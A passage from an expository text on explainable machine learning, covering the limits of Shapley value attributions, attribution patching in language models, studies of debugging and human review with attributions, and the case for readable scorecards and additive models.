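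The critics answer that supporters of the method promised more than this. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) quotes an early proposal that says a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0. This is true if a feature has influence whenever it can change the model's output for some case, as x₂ can when x₁ is 0. But the critics take "the prediction" to mean only the output for (1, 1), and "influence" to mean the ability to change that output while x₁ stays at 1, as many people who receive an explanation would. On that reading the promise is false, because x₂ has no influence but its contribution isn't 0.

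The reply is mathematically correct. The tree does not show an error in Shapley's theorem or in any computation, and the scores are "misleading" only by a standard they were not designed to meet. But accepting the reply also means accepting that a zero score does not show that an input was unimportant, and that a large score does not show that changing the input would change the decision. Anyone who gives exact Shapley values to an applicant or a judge has to explain these limits, because the scores appear to show both things.

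The examples also don't show how often this happens in practice, because their designers chose the outputs to make the scores cancel. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, a blog post, defends continued use on practical grounds. It reports from experience that SHAP and other methods usually gave a fairly coherent picture of the same model. The post admits this evidence is anecdotal, and a coherent overall picture matters more to a developer than to someone contesting one decision. Among the critics, Marques-Silva (2026) still called rigorous explanation with SHAP or LIME a myth in a July conference talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*.

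### What attributions cannot reveal about nearby cases

People often use attributions to judge what a small change in an input would do. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives an example where the exact value is a poor guide to this. The model is x₁ − x₂², and the person has x₁ = 16 and x₂ = 4. For this person, a small increase in x₂ lowers the output at a rate of 8 per unit. If x₂ is spread evenly from 2 to 5 in the reference population, the average of x₂² is 13 and the exact Shapley value of x₂ is 13 − 16 = −3. If it is spread evenly from 2 to 8, the average is 28 and the value becomes +12, so the sign changes even though the person and the model are the same.

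Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the whole gap. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input gets the attribution its own function would get alone. This differs from Shapley's linearity axiom.

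Integrated gradients and the usual interventional form of SHAP have both properties. Conditional SHAP values lack linearity when inputs are correlated, as in the unused-balance example, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

The theorem also assumes that the class of models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour the user might want to detect near the case with simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. The reference must also include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, which it almost always does.

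Under these conditions, suppose a user wants to tell whether the output rises or falls as an input increases near the case. The user applies some rule to the attributions. Let the specificity be the rule's success rate on the rising model where it does worst, and the sensitivity its success rate on the falling model where it does worst. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves equality, with 50% on both. No rule can guarantee anything better, however cleverly it uses the attributions.

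The proof constructs different models with identical attributions. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, the applicant earns $40,000 and the reference customer earns $80,000. Under model A, the log-odds of default fall steadily from 1 at $40,000 to 0 at $80,000. Under model B, they rise from 1 at $40,000 to 1.5 at $45,000, then fall to 0 at $80,000. Any complete and linear method gives income an attribution of 1 − 0 = 1 in both models and gives every other feature zero. Yet a small raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. The attribution depends only on the log-odds at the two incomes, so computing it more precisely would not reveal this difference.

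Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, or advising a person whether to raise or lower an input to get a better result. The other is finding spurious features, such as checking whether a diagnosis depends on a watermark in an X-ray image. They also cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero as a sign that some eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's estimate of patient survival. The theorem shows that the Shapley values could not guarantee this conclusion, though it may still be true.

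The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every model in a flexible class, which is a demanding standard, so its practical importance depends on how well attributions work on ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that even in a simple family of one-input formulas with random coefficients, the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and half of the models. They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and tested both uses on 20 cases per network. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. The SHAP values were estimates, so these experiments, unlike the theorem, do not separate the effect of the definition from estimation error.

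Several cases escape the theorem:

- **Linear models.** Dividing an input's attribution by its distance from the reference gives the coefficient, which describes the model's behaviour everywhere.
- **Very small changes.** The gradient gives the right answer for a smooth model if the change is small enough.
- **Direct tests.** The user can change the input and run the model again.

Testing a model directly often takes few runs. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for models whose output changes at a rate of at most L. If changing one input by up to δ can move the output by at least ε, n random trials detect this with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ, and they never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials give at least a 92% chance of detection. The number of trials needed rises steeply if several inputs may change together, reaching about 20,000 for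 ten inputs. But if an applicant asks about one specific correction, checking it takes only one new run of the model.

Although the formal theorem does not cover tree ensembles, whose output changes in steps, a stepped output can still reproduce the income example. The theorem does not rule out using exact attributions to divide the difference between a case and a stated reference, but it is a mistake to treat that division as a description of how the model behaves near the case.

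### Equally accurate models with different attributions

Even with a suitable definition, exact attributions can differ between models that perform equally well. In the earlier example, 50 of the 100 customers have both a high balance and high utilization, and 50 have neither. One model adds 4 to the score for high utilization, and another adds 4 for a high balance. They give every customer the same score, so they are equally accurate. For an applicant with both, the exact interventional values are 2 for utilization and 0 for the balance in the first model, and 0 for utilization and 2 for the balance in the second. Both attributions are correct because the models use different inputs.

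*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a general version of this. If two inputs play interchangeable roles in the data, swapping them inside a model leaves its accuracy unchanged and swaps their attributions. Conditional values avoid the conflict in the example by giving 1 to each input in both models, but this credits an input that each model ignores.

Researchers call a set of models with nearly equal accuracy a Rashomon set. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared the SHAP attributions of models that made the same predictions and found substantial disagreement in 35.4% of comparisons. Models of the same type can disagree too. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that networks that differed only in their random starting values often had markedly different attributions, even for inputs they put in the same class. Including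 slightly less accurate models in the set hardly changed how much the explanations disagreed, particularly for images.

On some datasets, attributions differ less from model to model. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that LIME gave 27 wine-quality models from two families the same top input on every test case. SHAP preserved more of the variation between models, so some of the agreement may come from LIME's simple local fits.

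Exact attribution removes run-to-run instability, but the reasons can still depend on an arbitrary choice among equally good models. A lender that compares the models' explanations before choosing a model can pick the reasons it prefers without losing accuracy.

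## Debugging models and reviewing cases with fast attributions

Suppose a developer at the lender notices that utilization has by far the largest attribution in most refusals from one branch. The branch's records show that its software enters 999% whenever the figure is missing. The developer can then correct those entries and rerun the model to count the refusals the mistake caused. That count is the same whether the original attribution was 3.1 or 2.6. If the records had been correct, the developer would have lost an hour, but no applicant would have received a wrong reason.

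Developers can also tolerate error when debugging because they usually look at many cases together. An attribution from a single random order is useless for explaining one refusal. But if the developer averages over 10,000 similar refusals and draws a separate order for each, the random error shrinks by a factor of 100 because the errors are independent. Averaging does not remove an error that goes in the same direction in every case.

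Errors in fast attributions are tolerable only when they produce false leads. If the attributions don't reveal a fault, the model is deployed with it, and applicants are harmed.

### Screening and confirming

Developers can combine a cheap score with a direct test in a routine like this:

1. Compute the score for every candidate, which may be an input, a suspicious word or a component inside the model.
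2. Keep the candidates with the highest scores, along with a random sample of the rest.
3. Change each of these directly, in the data or in the model, and measure how the output changes.
4. Act on the measured changes and ignore the scores.

The random sample is meant to catch what the score misses. If 300 randomly chosen candidates from the rest are all harmless, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rest matter, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. With 14,000 candidates, up to 140 that matter could still be missed.

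The fast score can be something other than an attribution. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search for shortcuts in text classifiers, such as a model that calls any film review positive if it mentions an award. The program first looks at real reviews that contain the word but have a negative label. If the model calls these positive significantly more often than it does without the word, the program runs a second test that takes more computation and uses counterfactual texts, which are altered versions of the originals. Otherwise, it drops the word.

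### Attribution patching and activation patching

Language models have so many internal components that researchers can seldom test them all. Suppose a researcher wants to know which components lead a model to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The candidates may be single neurons or attention heads, which move information between words. Activation patching tests one component as follows:

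1. The researcher runs the model on this prompt and on a second prompt with the names changed, and stores the component's activation (its internal output) from each run.
2. The researcher runs the first prompt again, but replaces this one activation with the one from the second prompt and lets the later layers recompute.
3. The change in a score, such as the log-probability of "Mary", is the component's effect.

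If a is the original activation, a′ the replacement and M the score, the effect is M(a′) − M(a). Attribution patching estimates it as (a′ − a) · ∇M(a), the change in the activation times the slope of the score. One backward pass gives the slopes for every component. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) states that activation patching takes on the order of n × k runs for n prompts and k components. With 100 prompts and 10,000 neurons, that is a million runs, while attribution patching needs 200 forward passes (one for each prompt and one for its altered version) and 100 backward passes.

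Activation patching computes the exact effect of replacing one component while leaving the others alone, not the component's Shapley value. Similarly, correcting only the applicant's utilization entry lowers the log-odds by 4, although the entry's Shapley value is 2. If two components do the same job, replacing either one may change nothing, because the other still does it.

Screening with this estimate can miss components that have large effects, because the estimate is unreliable wherever the slope is close to zero at the original activation (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026). Suppose moving the activation a fraction t of the way to its replacement changes the score by 4t². The full replacement changes the score by 4, but the slope at the start is zero, so the estimate is zero and the component never reaches the shortlist. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified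 two kinds of failure that produce such misses, changed the method to reduce both, and gave a way to bound the probability that some misses remain.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the error for 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to nine billion parameters. For the five attention heads or other components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by its true effect on a name task like the one above but 27th by the estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. The reference list for that task has 20 heads, so a researcher who confirmed only the top 20 estimates would not have tested that head.

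Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to how later layers respond to the changed activation. They proposed adding half the curvature of the score, which fixes the 4t² example exactly (the curvature is 8, and half of it is the missing 4). This reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations but raised it from 22% to 47% in the other, where the replacement changed the activation too much for the formula to work well. The correction also takes an extra backward pass for each component. Activation patching takes one forward run for each component, so it seems the better choice for checking a component that someone already suspects.

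Four months later, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) tested the simple routine of checking the largest estimates with exact measurements. Using the equivalent of about 256 exact measurements per layer, this routine found nearly all of the ten largest effects in Google's Gemma-2-9B model. On some tasks, getting accurate values for all the neurons took far more work. The table shows how many of a layer's 14,336 neurons the researchers had to check, starting with the largest estimates, to reduce the total error to 1% of the total effect.

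| Task | Neurons checked | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 32 | 0.4 seconds |
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 2,416 | 16.4 seconds |
| Recalling a fact | 5,664 | 21.8 seconds |

Zhang and colleagues' method uses part of the computing time to measure a representative sample of neurons. It sorts the neurons into eight equal groups by the size of their estimates, measures a few from each group, and adds the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate. On Gemma, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates. Taking the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings. Errors in the largest estimates are therefore a poor guide to errors in the smaller ones, which is another reason to test a random sample.

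They also found that averaging over prompts leaves much of attribution patching's error in place, because the method tends to err in the same direction on a given component from one prompt to the next. Exact measurements on a separate set of prompts can correct the averages. On factual recall, this correction cut the error in the averages by 75–79% in the two models tested, but on the name task it raised the error by 52% in one of them. Developers should therefore check a sample of averages directly before relying on them.

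### Tests with planted faults

Researchers have tested whether attributions help with debugging by building models with known faults and checking whether the attributions reveal them. Most of these experiments use image classifiers, where an attribution is a map that highlights the important parts of the picture.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests. One replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers, starting from the output layer. The other trains a model on randomly shuffled labels, which it can memorize without learning anything useful about new images. If a method's maps stay the same after these changes, they can't help debug the model. Plain gradients and GradCAM, which highlights regions using the network's last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the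 way back through the network, failed.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, but the ranking of pixels by signed attribution stopped correlating with the original ranking almost immediately. An edge detector, which doesn't use the model, produced pictures much like some of the maps. *Sanity Checks* was therefore mainly a warning against judging attributions by eye. Its conclusions about individual methods are less settled, since *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) notes that guided backpropagation passes a reformulated test that uses images with several objects or parts of objects.

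In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of fault and tried 15 attribution methods, including integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP, on most of the faults.

| Fault | How the researchers produced it | What the attributions showed |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | Put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of bamboo | The background stood out |
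| Wrong labels | Flipped 10% of the training labels | Almost the same maps as with correct labels |
| Lost weights | Randomized the layers from the top down | Several methods did not react to changes in the higher layers |
| Unfamiliar images | Gave pictures of clothing to models trained on other images | Often similar maps, but mostly unrelated pixel rankings |

A similarity score of 1 means two maps are identical. For the misleading background, each map was compared with the same method's map of the background alone, and the scores ranged from 0.78 for KernelSHAP to 0.98. For the wrong labels, the maps from the two models scored 0.73 to 0.99, so a developer could hardly have told them apart.

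They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers and rate how likely they were to recommend a model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With gradients and with SmoothGrad, the model that relied on the background got a median rating of 2, while a sound model got 4. With integrated gradients, both models got a median of 3. Testers firmly rejected the models with other faults, but mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong.

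In that experiment, the researchers knew to look at the background. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when nobody knows where the fault is. One model estimated age from hand X-rays, and in training every image of a child before puberty carried a small hospital tag. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as faulty only if adding the tag, stripes or blur to other images switched more than 85% of the predictions to the associated class.

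On images with the tag, the faulty model's maps scored 0.65–0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. But a sound model's maps of the same images scored 0.46–0.61, even though that model did not rely on the tag. In a dog-breed task, the ranges were nearly the same, at 0.71–0.88 for the faulty model and 0.73–0.81 for the sound one. No method reliably revealed the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that, for images without the tag, the maps would not alert a developer. Their numbers are less clear, because for three of the four methods the fault did change the maps. Maps from faulty and sound models had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, which their own scale treats as weak. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable, concluding that some explanations may detect unknown spurious correlations. However, a developer usually has no sound copy of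 the model for comparison.

The 2022 study also included 200 participants, some of whom received a warning about possible false signals. Among those without a warning, the faulty model got a median rating of 3 with each type of explanation and 4 with no explanation. The explanations seem to have made people warier, but not enough to reject the model. Among those with a warning, the median fell to 2 only with an explanation based on named concepts, such as "tag", and stayed at 3 with SmoothGrad.

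### Later results and the value of exactness

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, revisited the problem of false alarms using pictures of cats and dogs. They put a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, on half of each in a second, and on none in a third. The model trained on the first set relied on the watermark. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random dog above a random cat, was 0.92 on images with the same pattern of watermarks and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

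All five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP, highlighted the watermark whether or not the model had learned the shortcut. Whether the test image contained a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. Clark and colleagues therefore doubt earlier reports that a map exposed a model's reliance on a photographer's watermark, since the map might have looked the same for a model that had not learned to rely on it.

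Their measure is somewhat unfavourable to the attributions because it uses absolute values, which hide the direction of each effect. In a model that has learned the shortcut, the watermark should consistently push predictions toward "dog", whereas in a sound model it should not. Signed attributions over many images might distinguish the two, as might a direct test in which the developer adds the watermark to a set of images and counts how many predictions change to "dog".

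Attributions have worked better in other settings. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) tests them on a speech emotion classifier whose training data contained planted coughs. The attributions located the coughs with an average score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In one example, a model trained on the original recordings also gave the cough some importance, but much less than the word "great". *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) proposes a test that ranks image regions by their average importance to the model across many images. The test compares this ranking with the ranking for a second model trained to predict a sensitive attribute, such as a patient's sex. If the rankings agree, the first model may be using the same information as a shortcut.

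None of these image experiments computed exact Shapley values, which would be infeasible for thousands of separate pixels. But we can work out from the definition where exact values would have helped.

- **Lost weights.** Exact values would help here. They add up to the gap between the model's outputs for the image and the reference, so if randomizing the weights changes that gap, the attributions must change too. A rough estimate with the correct total has the same advantage, so a developer can avoid this failure without exact computation.
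- **Visible watermarks.** Exact values would probably still highlight a watermark in a sound model if it affected the output. The model trained without watermarks did slightly worse on images that had them, which suggests that they did affect it.
- **Unknown tags.** The reference matters more than exactness. Suppose a model adds 4 to the score for a class when it sees a tag, and a fifth of the reference images have one. In an image without the tag, the area where it would appear has an exact value of −0.8. Against a single blank image, the value is zero.
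- **Wrong labels.** Two models can use the same pixels to reach different answers, so exact maps might look just as similar. Comparing the model's predictions with the recorded labels is a more direct check.

Exact measurement would have made a clearer difference for GPT-2's misranked attention head, where the estimate was wrong. Even in that case, the researcher needs exact measurements only for a shortlist and a sample of the rest.

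### People who review individual cases

Fraud analysts and doctors usually look at one case at a time, so they can't average out errors in the attributions. They also seldom have time to change the inputs and run the model again. There is only weak evidence that better attributions help them make better decisions.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran a controlled study in which 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews across five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. Participants saw the model's risk score for each case. In some reviews, they also saw a chart of the four largest attributions with short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". The control reviews included no explanation. Participants then judged the case "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong.

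The amortized explainers described earlier produced the charts, with one explainer for each of eight definitions of the Shapley value. The definitions differ in how they fill in unknown inputs. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means better odds of a correct decision, or of a higher confidence rating, than with no explanation. For clarity ratings, the comparison is with the average explanation instead.

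| What replaces the unknown inputs | Same top input as KernelSHAP | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 90% | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average values | 83% | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Random values from the whole range | 86% | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Reference cases (interventional) | 80% | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Reference values, drawn separately for each input | 82% | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
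| Similar reference cases (conditional) | 63% | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Altered cases with a different outcome | 53% | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Reference cases with a chosen range of outputs | 90% | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No definition significantly improved accuracy, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. Confidence rose in every row, though only slightly in some. The best definition had an odds ratio of 1.19 for accuracy, and the reported standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.7. If reviewers were right 80% of the time without explanations, that interval would correspond to accuracy between 76% and 87% with explanations.

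Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is concerning, but it does not show that participants followed wrong scores more often. A direct test would count how often they accepted a wrong score with and without an explanation.

The study compares definitions of attribution, but does not compare exact values with approximate ones. Reviewers' confidence rose most with the two definitions that the network approximated worst, where the top input differed from KernelSHAP's in 37% and 47% of cases. The definitions also differed in other ways, so the poor approximation may not have affected confidence. But reviewers' confidence is no evidence that an attribution is accurate. A proper test would show reviewers exact and approximate values for the same definition. This would be feasible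 with the study's models, because exact interventional values for the log-odds can be computed for both logistic regressions and tree ensembles.

Studies of doctors have produced mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons. Their accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and SmoothGrad maps, so nearly all of the gain came from the prediction. When an explanation led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time. The review also found that doctors generally rated such maps as understandable and trustworthy, which is further evidence that approval is a poor guide to accuracy.

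*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a clearer benefit. The balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless lesions, was 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7% with an explanation added. The difference was statistically significant, although 20 dermatologists did worse with explanations and 22 did equally well with or without them. The system was designed to explain its predictions as a dermatologist would, so this result does not show that a chart of Shapley values would help.

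Explanations may also help people judge when to distrust a model. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, participants diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When the AI was wrong, their confidence fell by an average of 0.154 with explanations and 0.056 without them. When it was right, their confidence rose by 0.409 with explanations and 0.296 without. This pattern is the opposite of automation bias, but the standard errors were too large for a firm conclusion.

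None of these studies gives institutions reason to expect exact attributions to make their reviewers more accurate. The case for exact attributions is stronger when the reasons shown to the reviewer are also sent to the person affected by the decision. In the fraud study, the software wrote its short reasons directly from the approximate attributions. If a lender copied such reasons into a refusal notice, any error in the ranking of features would reach the applicant, who cannot rerun the model.

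## Models whose attributions can be read off directly

If a lender's model gives each input a separate term, the input's exact attribution is that term minus a constant, so the lender can avoid errors in ranking the inputs. Scorecards and additive models have this form. Short decision trees and rule lists do not, but people can still read the reason for an output directly from the tree or list.

### How readable models produce an output

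Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives a scorecard for predicting whether someone will be arrested within three years of release from prison.

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

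The user adds up the points and looks up the risk, which is 11.9% for a total of −1, and 26.9%, 50%, 73.1%, 88.1% and 95.3% for totals of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each point adds 1 to the log-odds. The RiskSLIM algorithm chose both the conditions and the points by searching for the whole-number points between −10 and 10 that best fit past records, with a penalty for each line on the card.

A rule list checks its conditions in order and stops at the first one that holds. Rudin's example predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that uses more than 130 factors.

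The usual software builds a decision tree one split at a time, while newer algorithms search for the best whole tree. Vidal and Ferry cite studies in which the newer algorithms were a few percentage points more accurate on new cases. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) found no such gain in its classification tests, but the optimized trees were smaller and so easier to read.

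The natural explanation for a prediction from a tree or rule list is the path or rule that applied, rather than a number for each input. This explanation may be long. For example, Rudin's list predicts no arrest only when all three rules fail, so the explanation is the whole list. Exact Shapley values can contradict such an explanation, as in the earlier tree where the input that guaranteed the output scored zero.

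A generalized additive model replaces the scorecard's points with curves:

log-odds = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d).

Here β is a constant and each f is a curve for one input. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model that learns its curves from many small decision trees. Training cycles through the inputs, and each new tree uses one input to correct some of the remaining error. The trees for each input add up to a step-shaped curve.

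### Why exact values cost nothing

Suppose the value function is interventional, so it averages the model's output over all the reference cases. Let mⱼ be the average of fⱼ over those cases. An input in S contributes the applicant's own term, and every other input contributes its average:

v(S) = β + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) over inputs in S + Σ mⱼ over the other inputs.

Adding input i to S replaces mᵢ with fᵢ(xᵢ) and leaves everything else unchanged. The marginal contribution is therefore fᵢ(xᵢ) − mᵢ for every S. The Shapley value averages this number over all orders, and since it is the same in every order,

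φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − mᵢ.

The lender computes the averages once and then needs one subtraction per input for each applicant. The formula holds even if the inputs are correlated, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove a general version of this result in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*. They also show that the conditional value function gives the same values only if the inputs are independent. The formula applies on the scale where the model is additive, which here is the log-odds, not the probability.

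For example, suppose a 22-year-old has three prior arrests, none under a local ordinance. Suppose also that 60% of the reference group have two or more prior arrests, 30% have five or more, 20% have an ordinance arrest, 20% are aged 18 to 24 and 30% are 40 or over.

| Condition | Points | Average points | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
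| Ordinance arrest | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Aged 40 or over | 0 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Age accounts for 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 and the number of arrests for only 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, although each adds one point on the card. Those points are the exact values for a different reference, such as a 30-year-old with no arrests. The lender or court still has to choose a reference, even when the arithmetic is easy.

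Additive models don't need estimated attributions, but they are useful for testing estimators because the exact values are known. Bordt and von Luxburg ran KernelSHAP on an EBM without pair terms, and the estimates fell almost exactly on the model's curve. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared overall rankings of the inputs for an EBM with pair terms. KernelSHAP's rank correlation with the exact ranking was 0.72 after explaining 25 cases and 0.87 after 500. LIME's stayed at about 0.63 however many cases it explained, and only about six of its top ten inputs were in the exact top ten. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in definition, since KernelSHAP divides each pair term between two inputs.

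### What pair terms add

A pair term fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) represents the combined effect of two inputs. The refused applicant's log-odds include a pair term of 4 for a short history combined with high utilization, along with 3 for the delinquency and 2.5 for the inquiries.

Let m be the pair term's average over the reference cases. Let aᵢ be its average when input i has the applicant's value and j comes from the reference cases, and aⱼ the same with the roles reversed. Input i comes before j in half of the orders and after it in the other half, so its share of the term is

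½(aᵢ − m) + ½(fᵢⱼ − aⱼ).

Of the 100 training records used earlier, 50 have a short history, 50 have high utilization and 40 have both, so m is 1.6 and both of the other averages are 2. History and utilization therefore each get ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 2 = 1.2, as they did with interventional TreeSHAP. A model with 20 inputs and 100 pair terms needs about 200 such averages per applicant, while brute force would go through a million subsets.

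Pair terms make the model itself harder to read, because there is more than one way to write it. If h and u are 1 for an applicant with a short history and high utilization and 0 otherwise, then

4hu = 2h + 2u + 4(h − ½)(u − ½) − 1.

The left side has no separate effect for history, but on the right side a short history adds 2. Both sides give every applicant the same score and the same Shapley values. A lender that publishes its curves must therefore state its convention, such as requiring every pair term to average to zero across each of its inputs.

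How much pair terms improve accuracy depends on the data. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) reports that adding them cut an EBM's error in predicting bike rentals from 99.8 to 49.4. The error was 40.6 for XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees (tree ensembles in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it). On census data, the pair terms raised the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, only from 0.928 to 0.929.

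### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explanations of opaque ones. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the first. If the two always agreed, nobody would need the original, more complicated model. If they agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and the person who receives it cannot tell whether their case is among that 10%.

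This does not quite apply to exact Shapley values, which divide up the model's output without imitating the model. They can be entirely correct, but they are incomplete because, as Bordt and von Luxburg note, different models can have the same Shapley values. In an earlier example, income had an attribution of 1 in two models, but a small raise would help the applicant in one and hurt them in the other. If both models are additive, their income curves show the difference immediately. This is the main advantage of an additive model over a boosted tree ensemble, since TreeSHAP can compute exact attributions for the ensemble's log-odds.

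Rudin also gives practical reasons for using readable models. If each entry has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with three. People can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects many judges don't know this.

Rudin also claims that readable models often lose little or no accuracy when the inputs are meaningful facts in a table. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and correcting the data improved the predictions much more. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model and then explain it. One team submitted an additive model instead and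 won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the readable and the opaque models.

### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Earlier, the Rashomon set, the set of models with nearly equal accuracy, was a problem because its members can give different reasons for the same decision. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin treats the set as a reason to expect an accurate simple model:

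1. Many outcomes are noisy. Two borrowers with identical records may differ in whether they repay.
2. Noise makes very flexible models do worse on new cases, because they also fit accidents in the training data. Analysts therefore restrict themselves to less flexible models, and many of these perform about equally well.
3. Simple functions can closely approximate many complicated ones, so a large set of good models is likely to contain some simple ones.

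*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) makes the third step more precise. If every complicated model has a simple model within a distance δ that is also in the set of good models, then good models at least 2δ apart each have a different simple model nearby. The set therefore contains at least as many simple models as the largest number of good models that are all at least 2δ apart.

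The argument depends on simple models closely approximating complex ones, which isn't possible for every problem. If an outcome depended on whether an odd number of ten independent conditions held, each with a 50% chance of holding, an additive model would do no better than guessing. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that a simple model can nearly match the best one, but only under assumptions like the one that such an approximation exists. The proof doesn't provide a fast way to find the simple model, and searching for the best scorecard or tree is computationally hard.

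*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several very different algorithms on the data. If they perform about equally well, there is probably a large set of good models, and it is worth looking for a simple model of similar accuracy.

### The accuracy cost on tabular data

Bin Tareaf and colleagues' data pass this check. They trained ten models on survey answers from 442,067 people to identify those who had had a heart attack. After they removed two inputs that could reveal the diagnosis, all ten models had an AUROC between 0.8395 and 0.8440. The EBM scored 0.8430, the same as XGBoost. CatBoost, another program for boosted trees, scored 0.8439, and even logistic regression scored 0.8405.

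TabICL, a tabular foundation model, had the highest score, 0.8440. Such a model is a neural network trained in advance on many tables, and it makes predictions for a new table by reading that table's training records, usually without further training. TabICL took 1,154 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, and the EBM took 0.1 seconds.

*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) found a similar result on LendingClub loans, where an EBM did at least as well as XGBoost. Cutting the number of inputs from 86 to 10 caused no substantial loss of performance.

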